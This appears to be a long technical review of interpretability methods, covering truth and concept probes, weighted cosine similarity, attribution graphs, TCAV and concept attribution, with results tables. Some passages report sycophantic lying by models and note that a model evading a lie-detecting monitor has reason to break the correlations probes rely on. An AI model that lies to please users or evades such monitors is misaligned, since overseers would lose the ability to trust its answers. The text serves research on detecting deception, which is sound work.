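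In the discussion of that work, a researcher proposed using negated statements, such as "The city of Beijing is not in China", to test whether a probe detects truth or just likely text. The correlation between a statement's truth and its likelihood according to Llama-2-70B was −0.63 in one such dataset and −0.89 in another. Truth probes often worked on these datasets too, which is evidence that they don't only detect likely text.

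Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on a wider range of truths and lies in Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type of data. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics also transferred well to one another, but they almost completely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two other kinds of lie. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as a lie. Two labels that usually agree therefore differed, as in Jayabahu's game. A probe trained on this second kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary datasets, well below chance.

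A probe trained on all the types of lie together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists even though training on narrower sets didn't find it. But this probe was trained on every type it was tested on, so the result doesn't show how it would do on a new type.

The angle between two probes predicts such failures only if the analyst takes the data into account. Suppose coordinate 1 has a variance of 1 on the new data and coordinate 2 a variance of 0.0001. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of only 0.32, but they rank the inputs almost identically because coordinate 2 hardly varies. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, therefore weight the cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the new data:

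$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}.$$

The similarity between two probes is the correlation between their scores on the new data, and in the example it is above 0.999. Each probe was compared with a reference probe trained on the new dataset, to test how well a linear fit to these similarities predicted the probe's AUROC on that dataset.

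| Data and model | R², weighted cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Gender, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| General text classification, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.656 |

They also explain why the relationship is nearly a straight line. If the classes are balanced, the scores follow bell curves, and the new dataset is easy for the best possible probe, then the weighted cosine is about $d'/\sqrt{4 + d'^2}$, where $d'$ is the probe's signed separation on the new data. The AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$. Both curves flatten at a similar rate, so AUROC is roughly 0.5 plus 0.56 times the similarity. At a $d'$ of 1, the similarity is 0.45, the linear approximation gives an AUROC of 0.75, and the exact value is 0.76. The relationship curves near the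 top, and the fit worsens if the reference is a difference of means (R² of 0.79) or if the analyst uses the covariance within the classes instead of the total covariance (0.83).

The weighted cosine still requires labelled examples of the new kind, because the reference probe needs them, and an evaluator who has them can measure the AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is more useful for explaining why a probe fails to transfer, and for showing that two probes with a small ordinary cosine may still detect the same thing.

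### When a correlate is good enough

If the only goal is detection, it may not matter why the score is high. Bhardwaj and colleagues used their probe of task progress to flag stalled robot runs. The probe was competitive with supervised detectors, even though it hardly responded to the instruction.

The argument holds only as long as the correlation does. Suppose grass appears in 90 per cent of photographs with dogs and 10 per cent of those without. A grass detector is then 90 per cent accurate at detecting dogs on a balanced set. If grass becomes equally common in both, its accuracy drops to 50 per cent, and no metric computed on the old data could have predicted the drop. The problem is worse for a lie detector, because when a model lies, the truth and the expected answer differ. Someone trying to evade a monitor also has a reason to break the correlation.

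Even when a correlation is stable, a probe that relies on it makes its errors on the people who don't fit it. In the biographies that Klein used, 85 per cent of the surgeons were men and 91 per cent of the nurses were women. A probe that detected only gender would therefore be 88 per cent accurate on equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, but it would misclassify every female surgeon and every male nurse.

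## Tracing a concept score back to its causes

An evaluator who suspects that a "surgeon" direction responds to gender can test it on female surgeons and male nurses. If she has no specific suspicion, she can start from a single concept score. The score is a sum, so she can list its terms to see which coordinates, parts of an image or earlier computations in the model produced it. Two directions that classify a test set equally well may get their scores from very different terms.

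### An input that breaks the usual correlation

In the two-coordinate layer, photographs without dogs average (0, 0), photographs with dogs average (1, 0), and brightness makes the coordinates rise and fall together. In a photograph with activations (0, −2), coordinate 2 is two standard deviations below its average, as in a very dark photograph, but coordinate 1 hasn't fallen with it.

The two groups' average scores are 0 and 1 along both the difference of means, (1, 0), and the discriminant, (1, −0.8), so the threshold midway between them is 0.5 in both cases. The *contribution* of coordinate $j$ to a score is $w_j x_j$.

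| Direction | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Score | Dog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 × (−2) = 0 | 0 | No |
| Discriminant | 1 × 0 = 0 | −0.8 × (−2) = 1.6 | 1.6 | Yes |

The discriminant's entire score for this input comes from the coordinate that carries no information about dogs by itself. Coordinate 1, the only one that responds to dogs, is exactly at its average for photographs without dogs. Separation metrics would not have revealed this, since the discriminant has the higher AUROC (0.88 against 0.76). Such inputs are also rare in a test set, where only about 8 per cent of photographs with dogs and 0.4 per cent of those without lie this far from their group's average relative to its spread.

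### Contributions that only cancel noise

The discriminant may be right about this photograph. If the usual correlation holds, a photograph this dark without a dog would have a coordinate 1 of about −1.6. The actual value is 0, and a dog would explain most of the difference. With bell-shaped groups of equal size, the odds are about 21 to 1 in favour of a dog. But if the photograph comes from a new camera whose images lack the correlation, coordinate 2 is irrelevant and the odds are about 1.6 to 1 against a dog. Coordinates 1 and 2 contribute 0 and 1.6 to the score in both cases.

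A variable like coordinate 2, which is useful only for cancelling noise, is a *suppressor*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure varies with age, so a good model corrects for age, and many attribution methods then mark age as important. For the same reason, a large contribution from a protected attribute such as gender doesn't prove that the model bases its prediction on that attribute.

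*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a problem with the same structure as the two-coordinate layer. Most of the methods it covers, including gradients and permutation importance, assigned some importance to the suppressor whenever the coordinates were correlated. Converting the weights into a pattern assigned it none, but a pattern describes the direction in general and doesn't explain the score of a particular input.

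An evaluator can therefore investigate an unexpected contribution by changing the input. Suppose brightening a photograph raises both coordinates by the same amount. The discriminant's score then moves only a fifth as much as the difference-of-means score, because 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The suspicious contribution therefore makes the score less sensitive to brightness on ordinary photographs. Correcting for correlations can help with real activations too. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) rescales and decorrelates the activations before fitting a probe, which substantially reduced the reliance on spurious correlations in several benchmarks.

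### Which part of the image produced the score

Coordinates seldom have a meaning that an evaluator can recognise, but positions in an image do. In a convolutional network, let $z_{c,h,w}$ be the activation of channel $c$ at row $h$ and column $w$ of an $H \times W$ grid, and let $v$ and $b$ be the probe's weights and bias. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues assign each position the contribution

$$\phi_{h,w} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_c v_{c,h,w}\, z_{c,h,w}.$$

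These contributions add up exactly to the probe's output, $v\cdot z + b$. The bias can be large enough to give every position the same sign, so the method spreads it evenly over the grid. It then enlarges the positive contributions to the size of the photograph and overlays them on it as a heat map.

The maps for an ordinary "car" probe often highlighted wheels and stretches of road. The map for a "building" probe highlighted an upper corner of the photograph, possibly because sky there indicates that the photograph was taken outdoors. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues consider this correlate hard to detect with other visualisation methods. Their explanation is uncertain, because a sky detector should respond to the whole sky, not just one corner. They suspect that the network can record absolute position because of how it pads image borders.

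The *segmentation score* turns the maps into a number. It requires a mask $m_i$ for each image $i$, equal to 1 at positions where the object is and 0 elsewhere. If $\phi_i^+$ is the map with negative contributions set to zero,

$$S = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \frac{\sum_{h,w} m_{i,h,w}\,\phi^+_{i,h,w}}{\sum_{h,w}\phi^+_{i,h,w}}.$$

If the positive contributions in a photograph add up to 5 and those on the dog to 1.5, the photograph scores 1.5/5 = 0.3. A probe that spreads its positive contributions evenly over the photograph would also score 0.3 if the dog filled 30 per cent of it, so the score needs to be compared with the average mask area. The score also depends on how the analyst distributes the bias, because this affects which contributions are positive.

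*Augmentation robustness* measures how little the score moves under a change that leaves the concept in place, such as flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If $\Delta z_i$ is the resulting change in the activations and $v$ has length 1,

$$R = 1 - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{|v\cdot\Delta z_i|}{\lVert\Delta z_i\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the change is perpendicular to the direction. In a layer with about 100,000 dimensions, like the one in this experiment, even a random direction would typically score 0.997, higher than most of the trained probes. Robustness is therefore informative only for directions that also detect the concept.

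The next table compares four types of probe, each trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without. Hard accuracy is the accuracy after replacing the backgrounds. In each cell, the first figure is for a probe with separate weights for each position, and the second is for a probe with the same weights at every position.

| Probe | Accuracy (%) | Hard accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Robustness to background |
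|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83 / 85 | 55 / 57 | 0.161 / 0.186 | 0.938 / 0.957 |
| Difference of means | 80 / 82 | 54 / 54 | 0.143 / 0.155 | 0.908 / 0.913 |
| Trained on object outlines | 63 / 73 | 59 / 61 | 0.231 / 0.225 | 0.990 / 0.993 |
| Average of logistic and outline directions | 83 / 85 | 57 / 59 | 0.193 / 0.205 | 0.957 / 0.968 |

Sharing weights across positions improved almost every score, probably because the network represents an object similarly wherever it appears. Averaging the logistic and outline directions kept the logistic direction's accuracy and gained some of the outline direction's alignment. No probe was well aligned, though. The best hard accuracy was 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

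With separate weights for every position, the outline-trained probe may partly have learned to find any foreground object, which would raise its segmentation score for all concepts. Its directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.336, compared with 0.086 for logistic regression. With shared weights, the average fell to 0.055.

More training examples improved the logistic and outline probes but not the difference of means. If grass appears in 99 of 100 photographs with dogs, the one exception hardly changes the average, but a classifier can move its boundary to fit it.

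Masks take a lot of work to draw by hand, so *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) generates them automatically. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model marks them in the images. *ConEx* keeps the attributes that appear often enough and computes directions from the marked regions instead of whole images. It measures alignment as the average cosine between a direction and the activations of new regions that show the concept. In ResNet50 the average was 0.68, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for three earlier methods. This measure leaves out regions without the concept, so a direction that responds to everything could also score well. Segmentation errors would also affect both the directions and the test.

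Heat maps can mislead even when the masks are perfect. Each position in a late convolutional layer draws on a large part of the photograph, so a contribution located on the dog may come from the grass around it. In vision transformers, attention moves information between patches, and Elisha and colleagues restrict their maps to convolutional networks because a patch vector can't be reliably linked to a place in the image. Masks also don't work for a concept without a location, such as "black-and-white photograph". Hard accuracy avoids the problem of misplaced contributions because it changes the image itself.

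### Which earlier computations produced the score

In a transformer, the residual stream is a running sum, so its score at layer $\ell$ along a direction $v$ splits into one term per module:

$$v\cdot h_\ell = v\cdot h_0 + \sum_{k\le\ell}\left(v\cdot\mathrm{Attn}_k + v\cdot\mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the modules in layer $k$. This split is exact, but a single module takes part in computing many concepts, so knowing that the MLP in layer 7 contributed 3.1 doesn't reveal whether the direction responds to the right thing.

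A sparse autoencoder gives a finer split. If its latents have values $f_i$ and output vectors $d_i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activations that it fails to reconstruct, then

$$v\cdot h = \sum_i f_i\,(v\cdot d_i) + v\cdot b + v\cdot\varepsilon,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. Suppose $v \cdot b$ is zero and a message scores 4.0 for toxicity. A latent that responds to insults has the value 3 and an alignment $v\cdot d_i$ of 0.8, so it contributes 2.4. A latent for capital letters has the value 10 and an alignment of 0.1, so it contributes 1.0. A latent for threats has the highest alignment, 0.9, but is silent on this message and contributes nothing. The remaining 0.6 comes from the error.

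Ranking latents by alignment alone would put the one for threats at the top. Tiwari and colleagues tested this kind of ranking on their truth probe, using statements that the model had been told to answer deceptively. Removing the 16 latents best aligned with the probe changed the model's answer in 6.1 per cent of cases, compared with 17.6 per cent for 16 latents chosen by both their alignment and their values. Their autoencoder reconstructed the activations imperfectly, with an average cosine of 0.89 between reconstructions and originals.

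Splitting a score into latents can settle a question that accuracy can't. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model to tell professors from nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training biographies, another case of perfect aliasing. On balanced data, the classifier was 61.9 per cent accurate on profession and 87.4 per cent on gender.

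They then listed the latents that most affected the classifier's output, and a person judged from example texts which ones were irrelevant to profession. Removing those latents raised accuracy on profession to 88.5 per cent and lowered accuracy on gender to 54.0, without new labelled examples. Accuracy in the worst of the four profession and gender groups, such as male nurses or female professors, rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent. Retraining the classifier without the latents raised it to 89.0. The method works only when the latents are clear enough for a person to judge, and gender is an easy case because words like "she" indicate it.

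### Graphs traced from a concept score

Latents at the probe's layer may themselves need explaining. *Attribution graphs* trace them back further with *transcoders*, sparse networks that predict an MLP module's output from its input. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, one feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers, so a signal that persists through the network doesn't need a new feature at every layer. The graph's nodes are the features active on one prompt, and its links show how much each feature raises or lowers the others.

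The researcher keeps the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. Let $d_{i,s}$ be the vector that feature $i$ adds to the MLP output $m_s$ at layer $s$ per unit of activation. The feature's direct contribution to a number $S$ is then

$$A_i = f_i \sum_s d_{i,s}\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial m_s}.$$

Usually $S$ is the *logit* of the next token, its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses the concept score instead and calls the method *concept-targeted attribution*. In its example, the prompt is a harassment report that quotes a toxic message, and the model continues it with the word "removed". A graph traced from "removed" would explain why the model produced that word, but not how it detected the toxicity.

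They applied the method to toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B, using a difference of means for each concept at every layer. The residual stream carries information forward, so a concept may be decodable long after the layer that computed it. They therefore traced the score from the *belief point*, the layer where the average score of the positive examples rises most from the previous layer, provided its accuracy is close to the peak. This was layer 14 for truthfulness, 15 for reasoning, 21 for sentiment and 22 for toxicity. Activations in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, and the concept score isn't adjusted for their spread, so the steepest rise may come later than the layer where the model first computes the concept.

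Palit and colleagues trained the toxicity direction on toxic sentences paired with polite rewrites so that it couldn't rely on topic. The probe was 90 per cent accurate, but in the graphs, two first-layer features explained much of its score. The researchers describe one as responding to insults about intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. On this evidence, the direction mostly detects offensive words. That may be enough for a word filter, but not for judging whether a message that quotes a slur is itself hostile.

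The descriptions of the features are less certain than their contributions to the score. The feature associated with slurs was also active in 87 of 100 film reviews, about equally strongly in positive and negative ones, where it is described as responding to the style of film reviews. At least one of the two descriptions is incomplete. An important truthfulness feature is described as firing on place names. Place names alone can't separate "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" from "The capital of Japan is Osaka", so the feature must do more than its description suggests or reflect something about the dataset.

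### Graph structure and probe accuracy

Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a graph predicts the probe's accuracy at that layer. They computed 35 properties of each graph, such as its density and its largest link, and averaged them over 100 prompts for each combination of concept and layer. They then trained a model on some combinations to predict the probe's accuracy for others.

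| Prediction from | Spearman correlation | R² | Spearman correlation after subtracting each concept's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy at that layer | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.59 |
| Graph properties, linear model | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Graph properties, boosted decision trees | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The last column gives the fairer comparison because it removes the difference in how easily toxicity and sentiment are detected. A baseline that uses only the layer can't account for that difference, and its correlation rises from 0.08 to 0.59 without it. The graph properties still predict better. However, neighbouring layers often have similar graphs, and the split could put layer 14 of a concept in the training set and layer 15 in the test set, which makes prediction easier. When a whole concept was held out of training, the correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment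 and reasoning.

At layers with accurate probes, the score depended more on a small number of strong features. The strongest activations and links were larger, and the graphs were denser. All these differences were clear for toxicity, but only density differed significantly for truthfulness.

Palit and colleagues suggest that graph structure could indicate concept encoding without a probe or labels, but their graphs start from a probe's direction, which takes labels to compute. They also measured accuracy along a different direction from the one they traced. The graphs explain the difference of means, while accuracy was measured along a discriminant computed from the 200 largest principal components. As the photograph at (0, −2) shows, the two directions can give conflicting results for the same input. The correlation therefore links the graphs to how decodable a concept is at a layer, not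 to whether the traced direction is aligned with the concept.

### Features behind the score and features behind the output

For each prompt, Palit and colleagues drew one graph from the concept score and another from the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the graphs, or in both, and recorded the concept score and how often the model's top token changed.

| Concept | Original score | Concept-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
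|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0% of tokens changed) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Removing the concept-only features moved the score towards zero or past it and mostly left the token unchanged, while removing the output-only features changed the token and mostly left the score unchanged. Psychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*. The reasoning scores were negative before any features were removed because the test prompts lay on the opposite side of the reasoning direction.

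Palit and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model represents concepts and chooses tokens through separate mechanisms. They chose the concept-only features because they were missing from the output's graph, so if the graphs are accurate, removing them should hardly affect the output. The table is good evidence that the graphs identify the right features, which matters for anyone using them to check alignment. But 46 to 60 per cent of the features in each concept's graph also appear in the output's graph, and removing these shared features often lowered the concept score more than removing the concept-only ones. The output-only sets were also roughly two to four times as large as the concept-only sets, which may explain part of their stronger effect on the token.

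The separation was weakest for truthfulness, where removing the concept-only features changed a quarter of the tokens. Tiwari and colleagues found something similar for their truth probe. Removing 16 latents that ranked high for both the probe and the model's answer changed 13 per cent of answers. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. The probe-only latents moved the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones.

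Results were weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model. The graph properties still predicted accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81. After subtracting each concept's average, the correlation was 0.34, and its confidence interval included zero. For a concept new to the predictor, the correlation ranged from −0.74 to 0.48.

The dissociation held in Llama for toxicity and reasoning. The truthfulness probe was only 55 per cent accurate, barely better than guessing, and removing its 11 concept-only features had no effect. Palit and colleagues count the sentiment score's change from −0.47 to 2.40 as the expected reduction towards zero, but the score ended up further from zero.

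### How well the features stand in for the model

Transcoders don't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so an attribution graph includes an error term for every layer and token position. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that these terms make the substitute model behave exactly like the original, but only on the prompt used to compute them. Barez and colleagues report that when transcoders replace all the MLPs without these error terms, the substitute's top prediction matches the original model's on only about half of the prompts in a large collection of text.

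An evaluator can interpret the features on a path but not the error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses two scores to measure how much of the graph the error terms affect. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error terms. The *replacement score* is the share of the total influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error term. Current transcoders reach about 0.89 to 0.90 on completeness but only 0.58 to 0.62 on replacement, because a long path is more likely to include an error term. Roughly 40 per cent of the influence therefore passes through at least one error term. These figures are for graphs traced from next tokens, and graphs traced from concept scores could score higher or lower.

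In the language model that Marks and colleagues studied, autoencoder errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so they carried information it needed. A concept with no feature in the dictionary would appear only in these error terms, so a direction may still depend on grass even if the graph has no feature for it.

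Keeping the attention patterns fixed also leaves out part of the explanation. If a toxicity score is high because the model attended to one insult in a long message, the graph can trace the information from that word but doesn't show why the model attended to it. The contributions are local estimates, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the largest ones as a shortlist to test by intervention. Removing an upstream feature that contributes 2.4 to a score may lower the score by a different amount, because attention and the later layers can respond to the change.

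## Attributing the model's output to the concept

A concept score can have the right causes and still not affect the model's output. To test whether it affects the output for a particular input, evaluators work forward from the layer where they read the score and measure how much of the output came from the concept direction.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Let $z$ be the activation vector at the chosen layer, $v$ a concept direction of length 1, and $g$ the rest of the network, from that layer to a single output number. This number is usually the logit of one class or token. The gradient $\nabla g(z)$ lists how fast the output changes with each coordinate of $z$. The *directional derivative* along the concept direction is then

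$$S = \nabla g(z)\cdot v.$$

The output's *sensitivity* to the concept, $S$, is the rate at which the output would rise if the activations moved slightly towards the concept. It doesn't depend on how much of the concept the input already contains, but the concept's *contribution* does, because it is the sensitivity multiplied by the concept score $c$.

A concept's contribution to an output is its score multiplied by the derivative of the output along the concept direction, a product usually called *gradient times input*. If a photograph has a "stripes" score of 3.0 but the derivative of the "zebra" logit along the stripes direction is 0, the stripes contribute nothing. If another photograph has a score of only 0.5 but a derivative of 2, the stripes contribute 1.0. *ConceptM³oE* (2026), which explains the predictions of a pathology model, uses this product because a concept that the model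 weights heavily should still count for little when it is nearly absent.

The product depends on which score is treated as zero. If photographs without stripes score 0.4 on average, the second photograph scores only 0.1 above that baseline, so its contribution is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

A filter is suitable for the factor that measures how much of the concept is present, and a pattern for the factor that measures how more of it would change the output. In the two-coordinate layer, the discriminant (1, −0.8) is a filter and (1, 0) is the concept's pattern. Suppose the output equals coordinate 2, which encodes brightness and no information about dogs. The derivative is 0 along the pattern, as it should be, but −0.62 along the discriminant scaled to length 1, which would wrongly suggest that dogs lower the output.

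### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues used the directional derivative to describe whole classes. Their sensitivity test, *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV), gives the share of a class's inputs for which the derivative is positive. If $X_k$ is the set of inputs in class $k$,

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}.$$

If the derivative along "stripes" is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means that the concept nearly always raises the model's output for the class, and a score near 0 means that it nearly always lowers it. On standard image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found the expected influences, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

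The significance test is a two-sided t-test of whether the average score over the roughly 500 runs with different random images differs from 0.5, the neutral value. The usual threshold is halved to allow for two hypotheses. The test measures the consistency of the effect, not its strength. If the 500 scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.009 and the concept passes easily, even though it raises the class logit for on average only 53% of the photographs.

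The score is even less informative at the last layer, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient is the same for every input. The derivatives along any given direction all have the same sign, and every direction, even a random one, gets a score of exactly 0 or 1.

Counting signs also discards the size of each effect. If nine photographs have a derivative of +0.01 and a tenth has −5, the TCAV score is 0.9, but the average derivative is −0.49. Taking a maximum can hide the outlier too. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which compares explanations of text classifiers, measures a concept's importance for a class by its largest contribution to any training example that the model assigns to the class. If all ten photographs had a concept score of 1, that importance would be 0.01. The evaluator should therefore look at the whole distribution, or at least at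 the average, the share of positive values and the extremes.

### Scores that change with the examples and the layer

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples used to compute it. They confirmed this on images, tables and text, and on models that combine images with text. In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score didn't keep falling as $N$ grew. They attribute this largely to inputs whose derivative is close to zero, where a tiny change in the vector flips the derivative's sign. They warn that an analyst could get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

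Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, model the problem for a single input. If the true derivative is $\mu$ and the estimate from $N$ examples has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt N$, the estimate is positive with probability $\Phi(\sqrt N \mu/\sigma)$. When $\mu$ is zero, this probability is one half for any number of examples. When $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.02, the estimate is positive 58 per cent of the time with 100 examples and 98 per cent with 10,000. Enough examples will reveal the sign of a weak effect, but an analyst may not be able to collect that many.

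Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, since the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues object that each run then has a noisier vector, which pulls the expected score towards 0.5. For example, if an input's derivative would have the right sign 98 per cent of the time when the analyst uses all the examples, splitting them evenly among ten runs lowers this to 74 per cent in each run, so the expected average score is also 0.74.

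Schnoor and colleagues would compute one vector from all the examples and replace the yes-or-no count with

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of input $i$'s derivative due to sampling noise in the vector. A derivative of 0.2 standard deviations then counts as 0.58 and one of 3 standard deviations as 0.999. If the noise is normally distributed and the analyst has no prior expectation about $\mu$, each term is the probability that the true derivative is positive.

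This makes better use of a fixed set of examples, provided the analyst can estimate $\tau_i$ well. But it measures a derivative's size only relative to the noise. If the vector is precise enough, the nine derivatives of +0.01 each count as almost 1 and the −5 counts as 0, so the score is 0.9 again.

TCAV scores can also change from one layer to the next, partly because the concept vectors differ between layers. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) measures how far the significant scores for a concept and a class agree across layers on whether the concept pushes towards or away from the class. Over the last eight convolutional layers of a ResNet-50, consistency averaged 0.868 across 96 concept-class pairs, but it was below 0.5 for 13 pairs and below 0.2 for 7 of those. Two auditors who each tested a different single layer could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about some concepts.

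*GCAV* (2025) reduces the fluctuation in scores across layers by combining each concept's vectors from several layers into one global vector. The steadier scores are not necessarily more accurate, because the output may really be more sensitive to a concept at some layers than at others.

### Four ways to compute a contribution

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) compares gradient times input with two other ways to measure a concept's contribution to the output. In this framework, an encoder turns the activations into amounts $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ of $k$ concepts, and a decoder turns them back into an activation vector, as in a sparse autoencoder. Let $\gamma(c)$ be the output the rest of the network computes from the decoded vector.

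- *Insertion* starts with no concepts and adds concept $i$: $\gamma(0,\dots,c_i,\dots,0) - \gamma(0)$.
- *Occlusion* starts with all the concepts and sets concept $i$ to zero: $\gamma(c) - \gamma(c_1,\dots,0,\dots,c_k)$.
- *Gradient times input* uses the slope at the input: $c_i\,\partial\gamma/\partial c_i$, evaluated at $c$.

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the slope along the straight line from no concepts to the input's actual amounts:

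$$c_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial c_i}(t\,c)\,dt.$$

The next table applies all four to two concepts, each present in the amount 1. In the second column, the output is the sum of the two amounts. In the third, the output requires both concepts, as a zebra detector might require stripes and a horse's shape. In the last, either concept is enough. Each entry is one concept's contribution, and the other concept's is the same.

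| Rule | $c_1 + c_2$ | $c_1 \times c_2$ | $\min(1,\, c_1 + c_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All four rules agree when the output is a sum. When the output needs both concepts, adding one alone has no effect, so insertion assigns zero credit to each, while occlusion and gradient times input credit each with the whole output. When either concept is enough, removing one changes nothing, and the output has levelled off, so its gradient is zero. Occlusion and gradient times input therefore assign zero credit to both concepts, even though together they produced the entire output.

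### When contributions add up

An attribution is *complete* if the contributions and the baseline $\gamma(0)$ add up to the output. Integrated gradients is complete for any smooth $\gamma$ because it adds up the changes in the output along the line. The other three rules are complete whenever $\gamma$ is *affine*, meaning $\gamma(c) = b + \sum_i a_i c_i$, and all four rules then give the contributions $a_i c_i$. $\gamma$ is affine if the decoder is linear and the evaluator explains a logit from the last layer before it. It is generally not affine if she uses an earlier layer or explains a probability.

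Kůr and colleagues show that the gap between the model's output and the sum of the contributions has two sources. One is *fidelity error*, which arises because the decoder doesn't reproduce the activations perfectly, so $\gamma(c)$ differs from the model's real output. It is at most the reconstruction error times the largest factor by which the rest of the network can amplify a change. The other is *additivity error*, the gap between $\gamma(c)$ and the sum of the contributions. For insertion, occlusion and gradient times input, it is at most

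$$M\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c\rVert^4},$$

where $M$ limits how quickly the gradient of $\gamma$ can change. For the product in the table, $M$ is 1 and $\lVert c\rVert^4$ is 4, so the limit is 2. The actual error is 1 for each of the three rules.

They tested these limits on a ResNet-50 with five kinds of autoencoder. For the four with affine decoders, the contributions added up to $\gamma(c)$ apart from rounding. The limit on fidelity error was about four times the actual error just before the final layer and about ten times one stage earlier. With a non-linear decoder, the limit on the total error was 100 to 1,000 times too high, so it isn't useful in practice there.

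Completeness is a property of a whole set of concepts, and an evaluator with a single direction has only one term of the sum. Some models make the full sum available by design. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the logit of every output token splits exactly into contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. The contribution of known concept $i$ to a passage is

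$$\sum_t k_{i,t}\; K_i\cdot W_{y_t},$$

where $k_{i,t}$ is the amount of the concept at position $t$, $K_i$ is its vector and $W_{y_t}$ is the output vector of the token produced there. If the residual is large, the list of concepts explains little of the output.

*FaCT* (2025) splits an image classifier's logit by concept and position, with weights that depend on the image. A concept that is strongly active in an unimportant part of the image can therefore contribute little. In practice, heat maps of concept activity looked much like heat maps of concept contributions. Neither kind of split guarantees that the concepts match their names, a question that Kůr and colleagues also leave to separate tests.

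### Credit for correlated concepts

When two concept directions are similar, the derivative along one can be large even if the network uses only the other. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and points exactly along the "necktie" direction, so the network uses only neckties. If the "beard" direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the "necktie" direction, the derivative along "beard" is still 0.8. This can easily happen, since beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men in a well-known set of celebrity photographs, and the concept vectors computed from them point in nearly the same direction.

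*ICON decomposition* deals with this by making the concepts compete. It asks how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains, given all the others and the outcome that the model predicts. The calculation has four steps:

1. Using a method called partial least squares, find the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of neurons that have the highest covariance across the test inputs. The outcome counts as one of the concepts.
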